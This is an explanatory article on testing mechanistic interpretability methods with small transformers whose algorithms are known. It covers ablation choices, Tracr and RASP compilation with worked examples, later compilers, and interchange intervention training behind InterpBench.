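# Small transformers with known algorithms as tests of interpretability methods

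## Why interpretability methods are tested on models with a known algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output, using the network's weights and internal activations as well as its answers. Most of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's algorithm comes from training rather than from a programmer, so it has no documentation. Training adjusts the network's weights, from thousands in a toy model to many billions in a commercial one, until the outputs are good enough. An interpretability method analyzes the trained network and gives a partial account of its algorithm, such as a list of the components that matter for some task or a set of properties that the network represents internally.

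Explanations of an ordinary language model's internal computation are hard to check because researchers lack ground truth, the facts about that computation with which they could compare a method's output. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, identifies this lack as something that holds interpretability methods back. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that procedures for checking explanations are also hard to validate. Researchers would need to test whether a procedure distinguishes true explanations from false ones, but nobody has the true explanations for the models of interest.

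Researchers therefore test interpretability methods on models whose algorithm is already known. Most are small transformers that do simple tasks, such as sorting a list, adding numbers or matching brackets. Such a model, together with its ground truth, is called a testbed.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or game moves. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because the layers only add, the stream after layer $\ell$ is the starting vector plus everything written so far:

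$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

This sum is what lets a researcher ask what one component contributed.

The two terms inside the bracket are the two types of layer. Attention layers consist of several heads, which move information between positions. Lindner and colleagues describe each head by two matrices. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the information comes from. It gives every pair of positions a score, $x_t W_{QK} x_s^\top$, and a softmax function turns the scores for position $t$ into positive weights that sum to one. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head copies. The head adds the weighted average of the vectors $x_s W_{OV}$ to position $t$.

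MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector at that position by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then multiply the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction.

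### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. The further the residual stream points in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that pushing the activation along the direction should change the model's behaviour in a corresponding way.

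Superposition occurs when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated features, and examining neurons one at a time no longer shows what each feature is. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, but much of the work on interpretability methods assumes it.

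Researchers represent a model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the routes between them through the residual stream as edges. A circuit is the part of this graph that carries out a given computation.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from the residual stream whether a sentence is in the past tense, the residual stream contains that information. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses it.

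A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions, meant to be features. An encoder turns $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, and the second rewards leaving most coefficients at zero. This formula doesn't include how the model uses the activation, so an SAE can reconstruct the activation well from directions that the model doesn't use in its computation.

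### Ablation, and why the choice of replacement matters

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its activation and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input, drawn at random. An interchange intervention also uses the value from another input, but the researcher chooses that input so that a hypothesis about the component predicts the new output. Gupta and colleagues use "resample ablation" and "interchange intervention" as names for one operation, and the mechanics are identical.

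A toy task with three equally common inputs shows how far the answers can diverge. Head A writes 1, 5 and 12 for the three inputs, and head B always writes −4. A later neuron adds the two numbers and applies ReLU, so it outputs 0, 1 and 8. We then run the model on the third input and intervene on one head at a time.

| Intervention | Value of head A | Output | Value of head B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
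| None | 12 | 8 | −4 | 8 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| Resample ablation, averaged over all three sources | 1, 5 or 12 | 3 | −4 | 8 |
| Interchange intervention from the second input | 5 | 1 | −4 | 8 |

Removing head A lowers performance by 8, 6, 5 or 7 points, depending on the method. The results differ more for head B, where only zero ablation has an effect and the other three methods have none. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain the general pattern in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the inputs and leave what is constant in place. Zero ablation deletes both, but zero is an arbitrary value that may push the model into states it never normally enters. Head A, for example, never writes 0 on its inputs.

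Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects that are combined whenever a component's value is replaced. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing, as they call it, occurs when the new value passes misleading information to later layers. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, with a task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean, so most of the damage measured by these standard ablations came from spoofing.

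Miller and colleagues list six choices involved in an ablation, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven published studies and found no two that used the same procedure.

### Human-found circuits as a substitute for ground truth

When a model's true algorithm is unknown, researchers can treat a careful human analysis as the correct answer. They usually choose the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which proposes a new method for finding circuits, still calls this circuit ground truth and reports the percentage of it that the method recovers.

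The original paper already reported evidence that its circuit was incomplete. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce the performance of both equally. A search for sets of heads that violated this condition found large differences between the two, about as large as for a version of the circuit without several groups of heads.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) later applied three stricter tests. A circuit must perform as well as the full model, the rest of the model must retain no information about the task once the circuit is removed, and the circuit must contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. The indirect-object circuit passed none, and neither did another human-found circuit in GPT-2 small, which predicts that a war that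 began in 1973 ended in a later year. About 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the other could be removed without loss. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test detected no difference. But the compiled models serve as a control, because their results show that a circuit can pass all three tests and that the failures in GPT-2 small are not simply due to impossible standards.

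Missing parts are as much of a problem as surplus ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked at the prompts where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. The human-found circuit scored 0.956 for faithfulness when everything outside it was mean-ablated. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, measured here by how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but repeated only 15.2% of its errors. Because errors are rare (225 in a test set of 26,000 prompts), an average score hides this almost completely. The gap persisted when the errors were compared with correct prompts that had similarly narrow margins, so the errors were not just near-ties that any disturbance would flip. Restoring heads at 63 selected positions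 raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts. Switching from mean to resample ablation also lowered the original circuit's faithfulness to 0.644.

Comparison with the human-found circuit would penalize a method for finding those omitted heads. Agreement with such a circuit is some evidence for a method, since the circuit is far from random, but when they disagree, either the method or the circuit could be wrong. Gupta and colleagues call human-curated circuits "expensive and possibly unreliable".

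### Three sources of ground truth

A testbed can get its ground truth in three ways, and the guarantees differ a good deal.

| Source | How researchers obtain it | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in by a compiler (compiled model) | A compiler writes the weights from a program, with no training | The model carries out the program by construction, and the role of each component is on record | Whether a method that works on such artificial weights works on learned ones |
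| Trained in by constraints (semi-synthetic model) | Gradient descent trains the model while penalising departures from a chosen circuit | On the task's inputs, interventions have the effects that the circuit predicts, as far as tests confirm | Behaviour on other inputs, and the details inside each component |
| Recovered after ordinary training (natural model) | Researchers train the model on its task alone and then take it apart | Only what the researchers' own experiments support | Whether the account is complete, and whether a different account would fit as well |

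The programs in the first row are usually written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. Lindner and colleagues call their compiled models "not necessarily realistic". Most of the weights are zero, and no features are in superposition. Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic models intended to keep the known circuit while making the weights look learned. The training does not always enforce these constraints. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training to 30 new candidates and kept the 8 that passed their check. For natural models, they know of no established way to obtain circuits that are unique or provably correct. Models lower in the table are more like real language models, but their algorithms are known with less certainty.

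### Outputs, task variables and mechanism

"Known algorithm" can mean more than one thing. Othello-GPT, for example, is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. The rules of the game determine the correct outputs. They also determine the board position after every move, a variable the task requires because legality depends on it. But they don't determine which heads and MLP layers turn the list of moves into a prediction, or by what steps.

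Knowing the model's outputs does not establish that it represents the board position, because it may rely on a shortcut that gives the same moves on most games. A linear probe can show that the position is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. If changing the stored position changed the predicted moves to match, that would show that the model uses it, but not how the earlier layers computed it.

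In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many different explanations can fit one network. They trained a small MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also wrote down two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions matched them perfectly. They found 159 matches in total, with some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, although training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the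 number.

These models were not transformers, and a richer task may allow fewer explanations. Still, the result matters most for the bottom row of the table, where an explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that would. It also matters for compiled models. The program that produced the weights is the obvious candidate for the right description, but a method could return a different circuit that works equally well, and strict scoring would count it as wrong. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, raise the more basic objection that the field has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation".

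Which interpretability methods researchers can grade on a model depends on what they already know about it. The rules of Othello are enough to grade a probe for the board position in a model trained on the game, but grading a method that identifies the attention heads responsible for a behavior requires knowing the model's mechanism.

Researchers first build or choose a model and establish its algorithm, either by construction or by reverse-engineering. They then run an interpretability method on the model and score the output against that algorithm. Finally, they judge whether the score would carry over to a large language model, whose weights, features and tasks look very different.

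## Compiling a program into transformer weights

The most direct way to get a transformer with a known algorithm is to write the algorithm first and then calculate weights that implement it. Interpretability researchers mostly do this by writing the program in the language RASP and compiling it with Tracr.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) as a model of what a transformer can compute. Its variables are sequence operations (s-ops), which are functions that take the input sequence and return a sequence of the same length. Two s-ops, `tokens` and `indices`, are built in. On the input "hey", `tokens` returns [h, e, y] and `indices` returns [0, 1, 2]. These two correspond to the token and position embeddings at the start of the residual stream, and later s-ops correspond to what the layers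 add to it.

An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3]. The operation corresponds to an MLP layer, which works on one position at a time. RASP allows any elementwise function because a wide enough MLP can approximate almost any function of its input.

Moving information between positions takes two operations. The first, `select(keys, queries, predicate)`, compares every pair of positions and returns a selector, a matrix of zeros and ones with one row per query position. The second, `aggregate(selector, values)`, averages the selected values in each row and returns a default, here 0, for a row with nothing selected. For example, `select(indices, indices, <)` marks all earlier positions:

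$$\text{aggregate}\left(\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\ [10, 20, 30]\right) = [0, 10, 15]$$

The selector corresponds to a head's attention pattern, and `aggregate` to the weighted average that the head writes. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the ones in each row of the selector.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, since a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program therefore implies a model size, because each `aggregate` needs a head in a later layer than those that compute its inputs. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the implied sizes on eight tasks, and the best model exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. With one fewer layer, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Accuracy at sorting fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%, apparently because the smaller model counted how often each token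 occurred instead of comparing tokens in pairs. Training may therefore find a different algorithm from the one in the RASP program.

### Tracr's six steps

Weiss and colleagues left the calculation of actual weights out of scope. Tracr, from Lindner and colleagues, supplies it. Their main example, `frac_prevs`, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
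frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The user gives Tracr the program, the vocabulary and a maximum input length. Compilation then takes six steps.

1. **Build a graph.** Tracr traces the program into a graph that starts from `tokens` and `indices`, has a node for each operation, and ends at the output.
2. **Infer the possible values.** The vocabulary and length are finite, so every variable has a finite set of possible values. Tracr lists them with simple heuristics, which may include values that never occur but don't miss any that do. By default a variable is categorical: it gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value (a one-hot vector). The programmer can make it numerical instead, which stores the value as a magnitude in a single dimension.
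3. **Translate each node separately.** An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block. This is a lookup table for categorical inputs and a piecewise linear approximation for numerical ones. A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, with the selector determining $W_{QK}$ and the aggregation determining $W_{OV}$.
4. **Assign blocks to layers.** A block must come after everything it depends on, and attention and MLP layers must alternate. Finding the smallest such arrangement is a hard optimization problem, so Tracr uses a heuristic based on the longest path from the input to each node. Sun and Toneva note that the result often has more layers than necessary.
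5. **Construct the model.** Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others and reserved for it in every layer. Tracr does this in an intermediate language called Craft, whose dimensions have names, so the content of each dimension is on record.
6. **Assemble the weight matrices.** Tracr merges blocks that run in parallel, splits $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ into the four matrices of a standard attention layer, and writes out the weights.

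### Counting with `frac_prevs`

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embeddings: the one-hot token and position, and a constant 1 that the MLP layers use as a bias. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "xacx", these two dimensions end up with the following values.

| Content of the residual stream | x | a | c | x | Source |
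|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (one-hot) | x | a | c | x | Embedding |
| Position (one-hot) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Embedding |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second attention layer |

The model's first attention layer and second MLP layer do nothing. They are there only because the architecture has to alternate between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

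The head in the second attention layer turns a matrix of zeros and ones into an average. Its $W_{QK}$ gives a score of 1 to every position up to and including the current one, and 0 to later positions. Every input starts with a dummy token, BOS ("beginning of sequence"), which gets a score of 1/2. Tracr multiplies all the scores by 100 before the softmax. At the "c", the first three letters then score 100, BOS scores 50 and the final "x" scores 0. The softmax gives each of the first three letters a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and gives BOS about $e^{-50}$ times as much weight as each of them. $W_{OV}$ copies `is_x` into the output dimension, so the head writes $(1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$.

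The BOS token is needed when a row of the selector is empty. All the ordinary tokens then score 0, so without BOS the softmax would spread attention evenly over them, as if the program had selected them all. With BOS, the head attends only to BOS and can return a default value.

### Sorting three numbers

`sort_unique` sorts numbers that are all different. It counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and then moves it there:

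```
is_smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target = selector_width(is_smaller)
source = select(target, indices, ==)
output = aggregate(source, tokens)
```

(The listing that Lindner and colleagues print uses other variable names and has `<=` in the first line, but their text describes selecting smaller tokens.)

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Smaller numbers in the input | 2 and 5 | none | 2 |
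| Output of the first head | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| `target`, from the first MLP layer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of the second head | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Attention computes averages, so the model has to derive the count from an average. The first head attends equally to BOS and the $w$ smaller numbers, and the value it reads is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else. Its output is therefore $x = 1/(1+w)$, and the MLP layer recovers the count as $w = 1/x - 1$. The second head compares each output position with the stored targets. At position 0, it attends to the token whose target is 0, which is the 2, and copies it.

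### What Tracr leaves out, and why the weights are sparse

Compiled models have no layer normalization, a step in most transformers that rescales the whole vector at each position. This rescaling would make the stored size of one variable depend on all the others in the stream.

Tracr also rejects most programs that combine selectors with "and" or "or", accepting only simple cases where both selectors use the same variables. Adding the score matrices of two selectors gives a token a score of 2 if both select it, 1 if one does and 0 otherwise. This works for "and" if BOS has a score of 3/2, because after scaling the head attends only to tokens that score 2. For "or", tokens that score 1 and 2 should get equal weight, but the same scaling gives all the weight to those that score 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the two selectors use separate variables, no single $W_{QK}$ can implement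 "or" except for some very limited selectors. The programmer can instead combine the variables into one that has a value for every combination of their values, but two ten-valued variables then need 100 dimensions.

Attention can compare only categorical variables. A head can average numerical values over many tokens, but it must attend to a single token to copy a categorical value, because a blend of two one-hot vectors doesn't represent any value. RASP also can't express a head that makes some next tokens a little more likely, as many components of real language models do.

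The weights are sparse because of the fifth step. Each component reads from the few dimensions that hold its inputs and writes to the few reserved for its output, so nearly all other entries in its matrices are zero. Superposition can't arise, because every variable has its own dimensions. Those dimensions also line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so anyone can read the variables one coordinate at a time. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool may exploit this alignment. Rotating the coordinates would hide it, and training can compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, though this may change the algorithm.

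### Writing programs in bulk

Testing a method properly takes many compiled models, and RASP programs are slow to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to generate them with language models. They chose 121 algorithms, from adding one to each element to checking for palindromes. GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 49, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

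They accepted a program only if it passed five checks:

1. The RASP program runs without errors.
2. Its outputs match those of a handwritten Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. Tracr's own validator, which looks for programs that won't compile to an equivalent transformer, raises no objection.
4. Compilation to weights finishes without a runtime error.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

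Thurnherr and Scheurer then tested whether language models could write 101 of the algorithms in RASP. The best performer, GPT-4-turbo, solved 57 of them, given 20 example programs and five attempts at each task. Its pass rate was 96% when it wrote the same algorithms in Python. It mostly solved the easy RASP tasks, and scored only 0.29 out of 1 when tasks were weighted by their number of RASP functions. The models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

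Sun and Toneva list another 2024 collection, with 86 programs. Other researchers have generated far more programs by combining basic operations at random, to train models that recover programs from weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms.

Even a small set of unrealistic models can be useful for testing interpretability methods. Success on a compiled model doesn't show that a method works on trained ones, but a method that can interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret the simpler compiled ones, so failure counts against it. Lindner and colleagues call compiled models a minimum bar, but allow that some methods may rely on properties that only real models have. For instance, a method designed to separate overlapping features has none to separate in a compiled model. Failure is therefore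 strong evidence against a method only if the method doesn't need something that the compiler leaves out.

### Errors to expect when compiling

A program can be correct in RASP and still compile to a model that does something else. In *RASP validator fails for some programs*, langosco, a Tracr user, reported this for a running-sum program in which Tracr's validator found no problem. On the input 3, 2, 1, 1, the RASP program returned 3, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled transformer returned 3, 4, 3, 4.

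The program averages the tokens so far and multiplies the average by their count. The averages should be 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.75, but the compiled model's outputs match averages of 3, 2, 1 and 1. This is probably because `tokens` is categorical by default, so the head blends several one-hot vectors and the next layer treats the blend as a single token. The fifth TracrBench check would catch this error because it runs the compiled model. The Tracr repository has been read-only since April 2025, so a fix there is unlikely.

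Other errors come from how Tracr works or from the program itself. DeepMind's guide to the code explains the BOS requirement and warns that the compiled network is a reference model, which users must convert themselves to run in another library.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Averaging a categorical variable | The compiled model's outputs differ from the RASP program's, possibly with no warning |
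| Leaving out BOS | Heads with nothing selected average over every token, and counts come out wrong |
| Writing `<=` for `<` in `sort_unique` | Each number counts itself and moves one place too far: 7, 2, 5 gives an empty first place, then 2 and 5, and the 7 disappears |
| Giving `sort_unique` repeated numbers | Equal numbers share a target: 5, 5, 2 gives 2, 5 and an empty place. Adding a small fraction of the position to each number fixes this |
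| Compiling with causal attention (each position sees only earlier ones) a program written without it | Any step that needs later tokens fails; `length`, for example, no longer gives the length of the whole input |
| Dividing by a variable that could be zero | Compilation can stop with an error even though the RASP program ran, since the inferred values may include a zero that never occurs |
| Applying one function to many categorical variables | The MLP layer becomes huge, because its lookup table has an entry for every combination |
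| Converting the weights to another library incorrectly | The converted model disagrees with the reference model on the same input |

### Later compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addressed the size problem and added loops. ALTA is a language with its own compiler, and it describes an MLP layer by a list of rules that specify when a variable changes. To recognize $V$ words of $N$ letters, with $K$ possible letters at each place, a full lookup table needs $K^N$ entries, whereas ALTA needs $V$ rules. Its program for SCAN, the task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, has more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of variable values but compiles to fewer than 2,000 MLP dimensions.

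ALTA implements loops by using the same weights in every layer. One of its programs computes parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first is marked as done. In every layer, a position whose left neighbor is done combines the neighbor's parity with its own bit and becomes done itself. On the input 1, 0, 1, the parities are 1, 1, 0 after two layers, and the final 0 means that the number of ones is even. Each step of a loop uses one layer, so parity on $N$ tokens takes $N-1$ layers, and the longest SCAN examples take up to 512.

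ALTA also guards against the mistake in the running sum. If a head copies a categorical variable without selecting exactly one token, the result is undefined, and the interpreter stops with an error when a later operation uses it. Compiled ALTA models still lack layer normalization, and their attention still either selects a token or ignores it. Shaw and colleagues suggest that compiled models could serve as test cases for interpretability tools, but their experiments examine which algorithms transformers can represent and learn. When they trained transformers on parity from inputs and outputs alone, the models behaved as if they added up the ones and checked whether the total was odd. The models failed on sequences with more ones than they had seen in training, which the step-by-step program handles correctly.

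Other papers have changed the programming language or how variables are encoded. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modified ALTA to store a two-valued variable in one dimension instead of two. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) developed a separate language, PSL, which *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes as Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation.

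*Tracr-Injection* trains a pretrained language model to reproduce the internal representations of a Tracr model. More recent compilers write their circuits directly into pretrained models. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), the obstacle is that Tracr assumes bias terms in the MLP layers, absolute position embeddings and no normalization, and modern language models violate all three assumptions. The paper's compiler works around this and sets fewer than 0.06% of the weights to nonzero values. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several related projects that have put processors and a file system into Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. A testbed built this way would contain a known circuit among learned weights, but the rest of the model would be as poorly understood as before.

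Since the fall of 2026, language models have also written network weights without any compiler. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), AI agents start from an explanation and write transformer weights that implement it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied small, non-transformer game-playing networks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single reply. The model first specifies what each hidden unit should compute and then sets the weights to match, so every network comes with a description of its parts. Goworek and colleagues think this approach could provide more varied test cases on more realistic tasks, though the relevance of these cases to trained networks would still need to be shown.

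The description is only the writer's plan and lacks a compiler's guarantee, so a researcher would have to check it against the network. The weights also look no more natural than Tracr's. In one of Astra's networks for the video game Breakout, 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) rebuilt 21 transformers that AI had written for language tasks and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

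## Training a realistic model to follow a chosen circuit

The zeros in compiled weights can mislead researchers who choose a method's settings by its results on compiled models. For example, a method that ranks components by how much they write to the residual stream would do well on a Tracr model, where components with no role in the program write exactly zero. It would do less well on a trained model, where every component writes something. Gupta and colleagues think this threatens the validity of any evaluation that uses Tracr models.

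Researchers can repair this either by compressing a compiled model so that its variables overlap or by training a new model and penalizing it whenever its internal computation departs from the program.

### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried compression on their own compiled models. They added a single matrix $W$ that maps the original residual stream, with $D$ dimensions, to a smaller one with $d$. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through $W$ and reads from it through $W^\top$. All the compiled weights stay frozen, and gradient descent trains only $W$, to minimize

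$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term compares the final outputs of the compiled model $f$ and the compressed model $\hat f_W$. The second compares their outputs at each layer $i$ to keep the computation the same.

For `frac_prevs`, this shrank the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. Because the compiler had labeled every original dimension, Lindner and colleagues could see what the compression did to each variable. In an 8-dimensional version, the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions. The other letters, which the task doesn't need, disappeared, and the positions ended up in overlapping directions, which is a small case of superposition.

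Compression worked less well for the sorting program `sort_unique`. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seems to store it as a magnitude in a single dimension.

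This change makes the compiler's record wrong, so it can no longer serve as ground truth. With three numbers to sort, the record has the places 0, 1 and 2 in three perpendicular directions, but in the compressed model they are three points on a line. Scoring against the record would penalize a method for correctly reporting the line and reward one for reporting three separate directions. Researchers could correct the record by inspecting the compressed model, but then the ground truth would depend on their own reverse-engineering, as it does for a natural model. The layer-by-layer term penalized this kind of change but didn't prevent it. Looser schemes, such as a different matrix for each layer, might give more realistic models but would leave more room for the algorithm to change.

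Compression also doesn't touch the model's structure. Gupta and colleagues point out that components whose weights are all zero remain in the compressed model.

### Interchange intervention training

Researchers can also train a network to follow a chosen program instead of compiling the program into weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* and used it to build known structure into networks for image, navigation and language tasks. The researcher writes a program with named intermediate variables, called the high-level model, and decides which parts of the network should carry each variable. This assignment is called the alignment. Training then performs the same interchange intervention on the program and the network, and penalizes the network if its output differs from the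 program's.

The smallest example shows why correct outputs aren't enough. The program computes "and" from two variables, one for each input. The network has two hidden units, each aligned with one variable, and answers "true" if the units' sum exceeds 1.

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
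| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

The network answers all four inputs correctly. But if we run it on (false, true) and give the first unit its value from (true, false), both of the program's variables are true, so the program returns "true", while the network adds 0.45 and 0.50, gets 0.95, and answers "false". Each unit contains a little information about the other input, which the network needs to reach the threshold.

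Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the program agree. Here it started at 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. A single training update on one swap strengthened the connections and lowered the threshold, raising the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers. Ordinary training could not have enforced this agreement, because no real input produces the pair 0.45 and 0.50.

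### Why the strict version is needed

IIT swaps only the parts of the network that the alignment mentions, so the other parts can affect the output without raising the IIT loss. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three nodes that should compute $3x+2$, with only one node in the circuit. The aligned node A writes $3x$, node B writes $x+2$ and node C writes $-x$, so the sum is always $3x+2$. If we run the network on $x=1$ but give A its value from $x=4$, the output is $12+3-1=14$, which is the program's answer for 4. Every swap of A passes like this, so the IIT loss is zero. But if we instead give B its value from $x=4$, the output is $3+6-1=8$ when it should stay at 5. B and C both affect the output, and B supplies the "+2" that A was supposed to compute.

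Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed to fix this, also swaps the unaligned components and penalizes any effect. It uses three losses, summed over pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

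$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M^L(b)\big)$$

$M^H$ is the high-level model, which is the program, and $M^L$ is the transformer being trained. $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of $M$ on input $b$ when $V$ is set to the value it takes on input $s$. $V^H$ is a variable of the program, $\Pi(V^H)$ is the set of components aligned with it, $V^L$ is an unaligned component, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. The IIT loss trains aligned components to behave like the program's variables. The strictness loss trains the output to stay correct when an unaligned component changes, and the behavior loss is the ordinary task loss.

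In the example, the strictness loss would push B and C to stop depending on $x$. It would not prevent B from writing a constant 2, because swapping one 2 for another changes nothing.

### InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 semi-synthetic models made with SIIT. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a Tracr model. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by keyword and checking whether a number is prime. Each layer of the new transformer corresponds to the same layer of the compiled one, and each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The new models have up to four heads per layer, while Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads have no role in the circuit. Each head has half as many dimensions as in the compiled model.

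Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main models until it scored 100% on held-out inputs for both interchange intervention accuracy and its strict counterpart, the share of swaps of unaligned components that leave the output unchanged. The 69 models added later reached roughly 99.6% to 100% on both measures. Training usually took one to eight hours on one graphics card.

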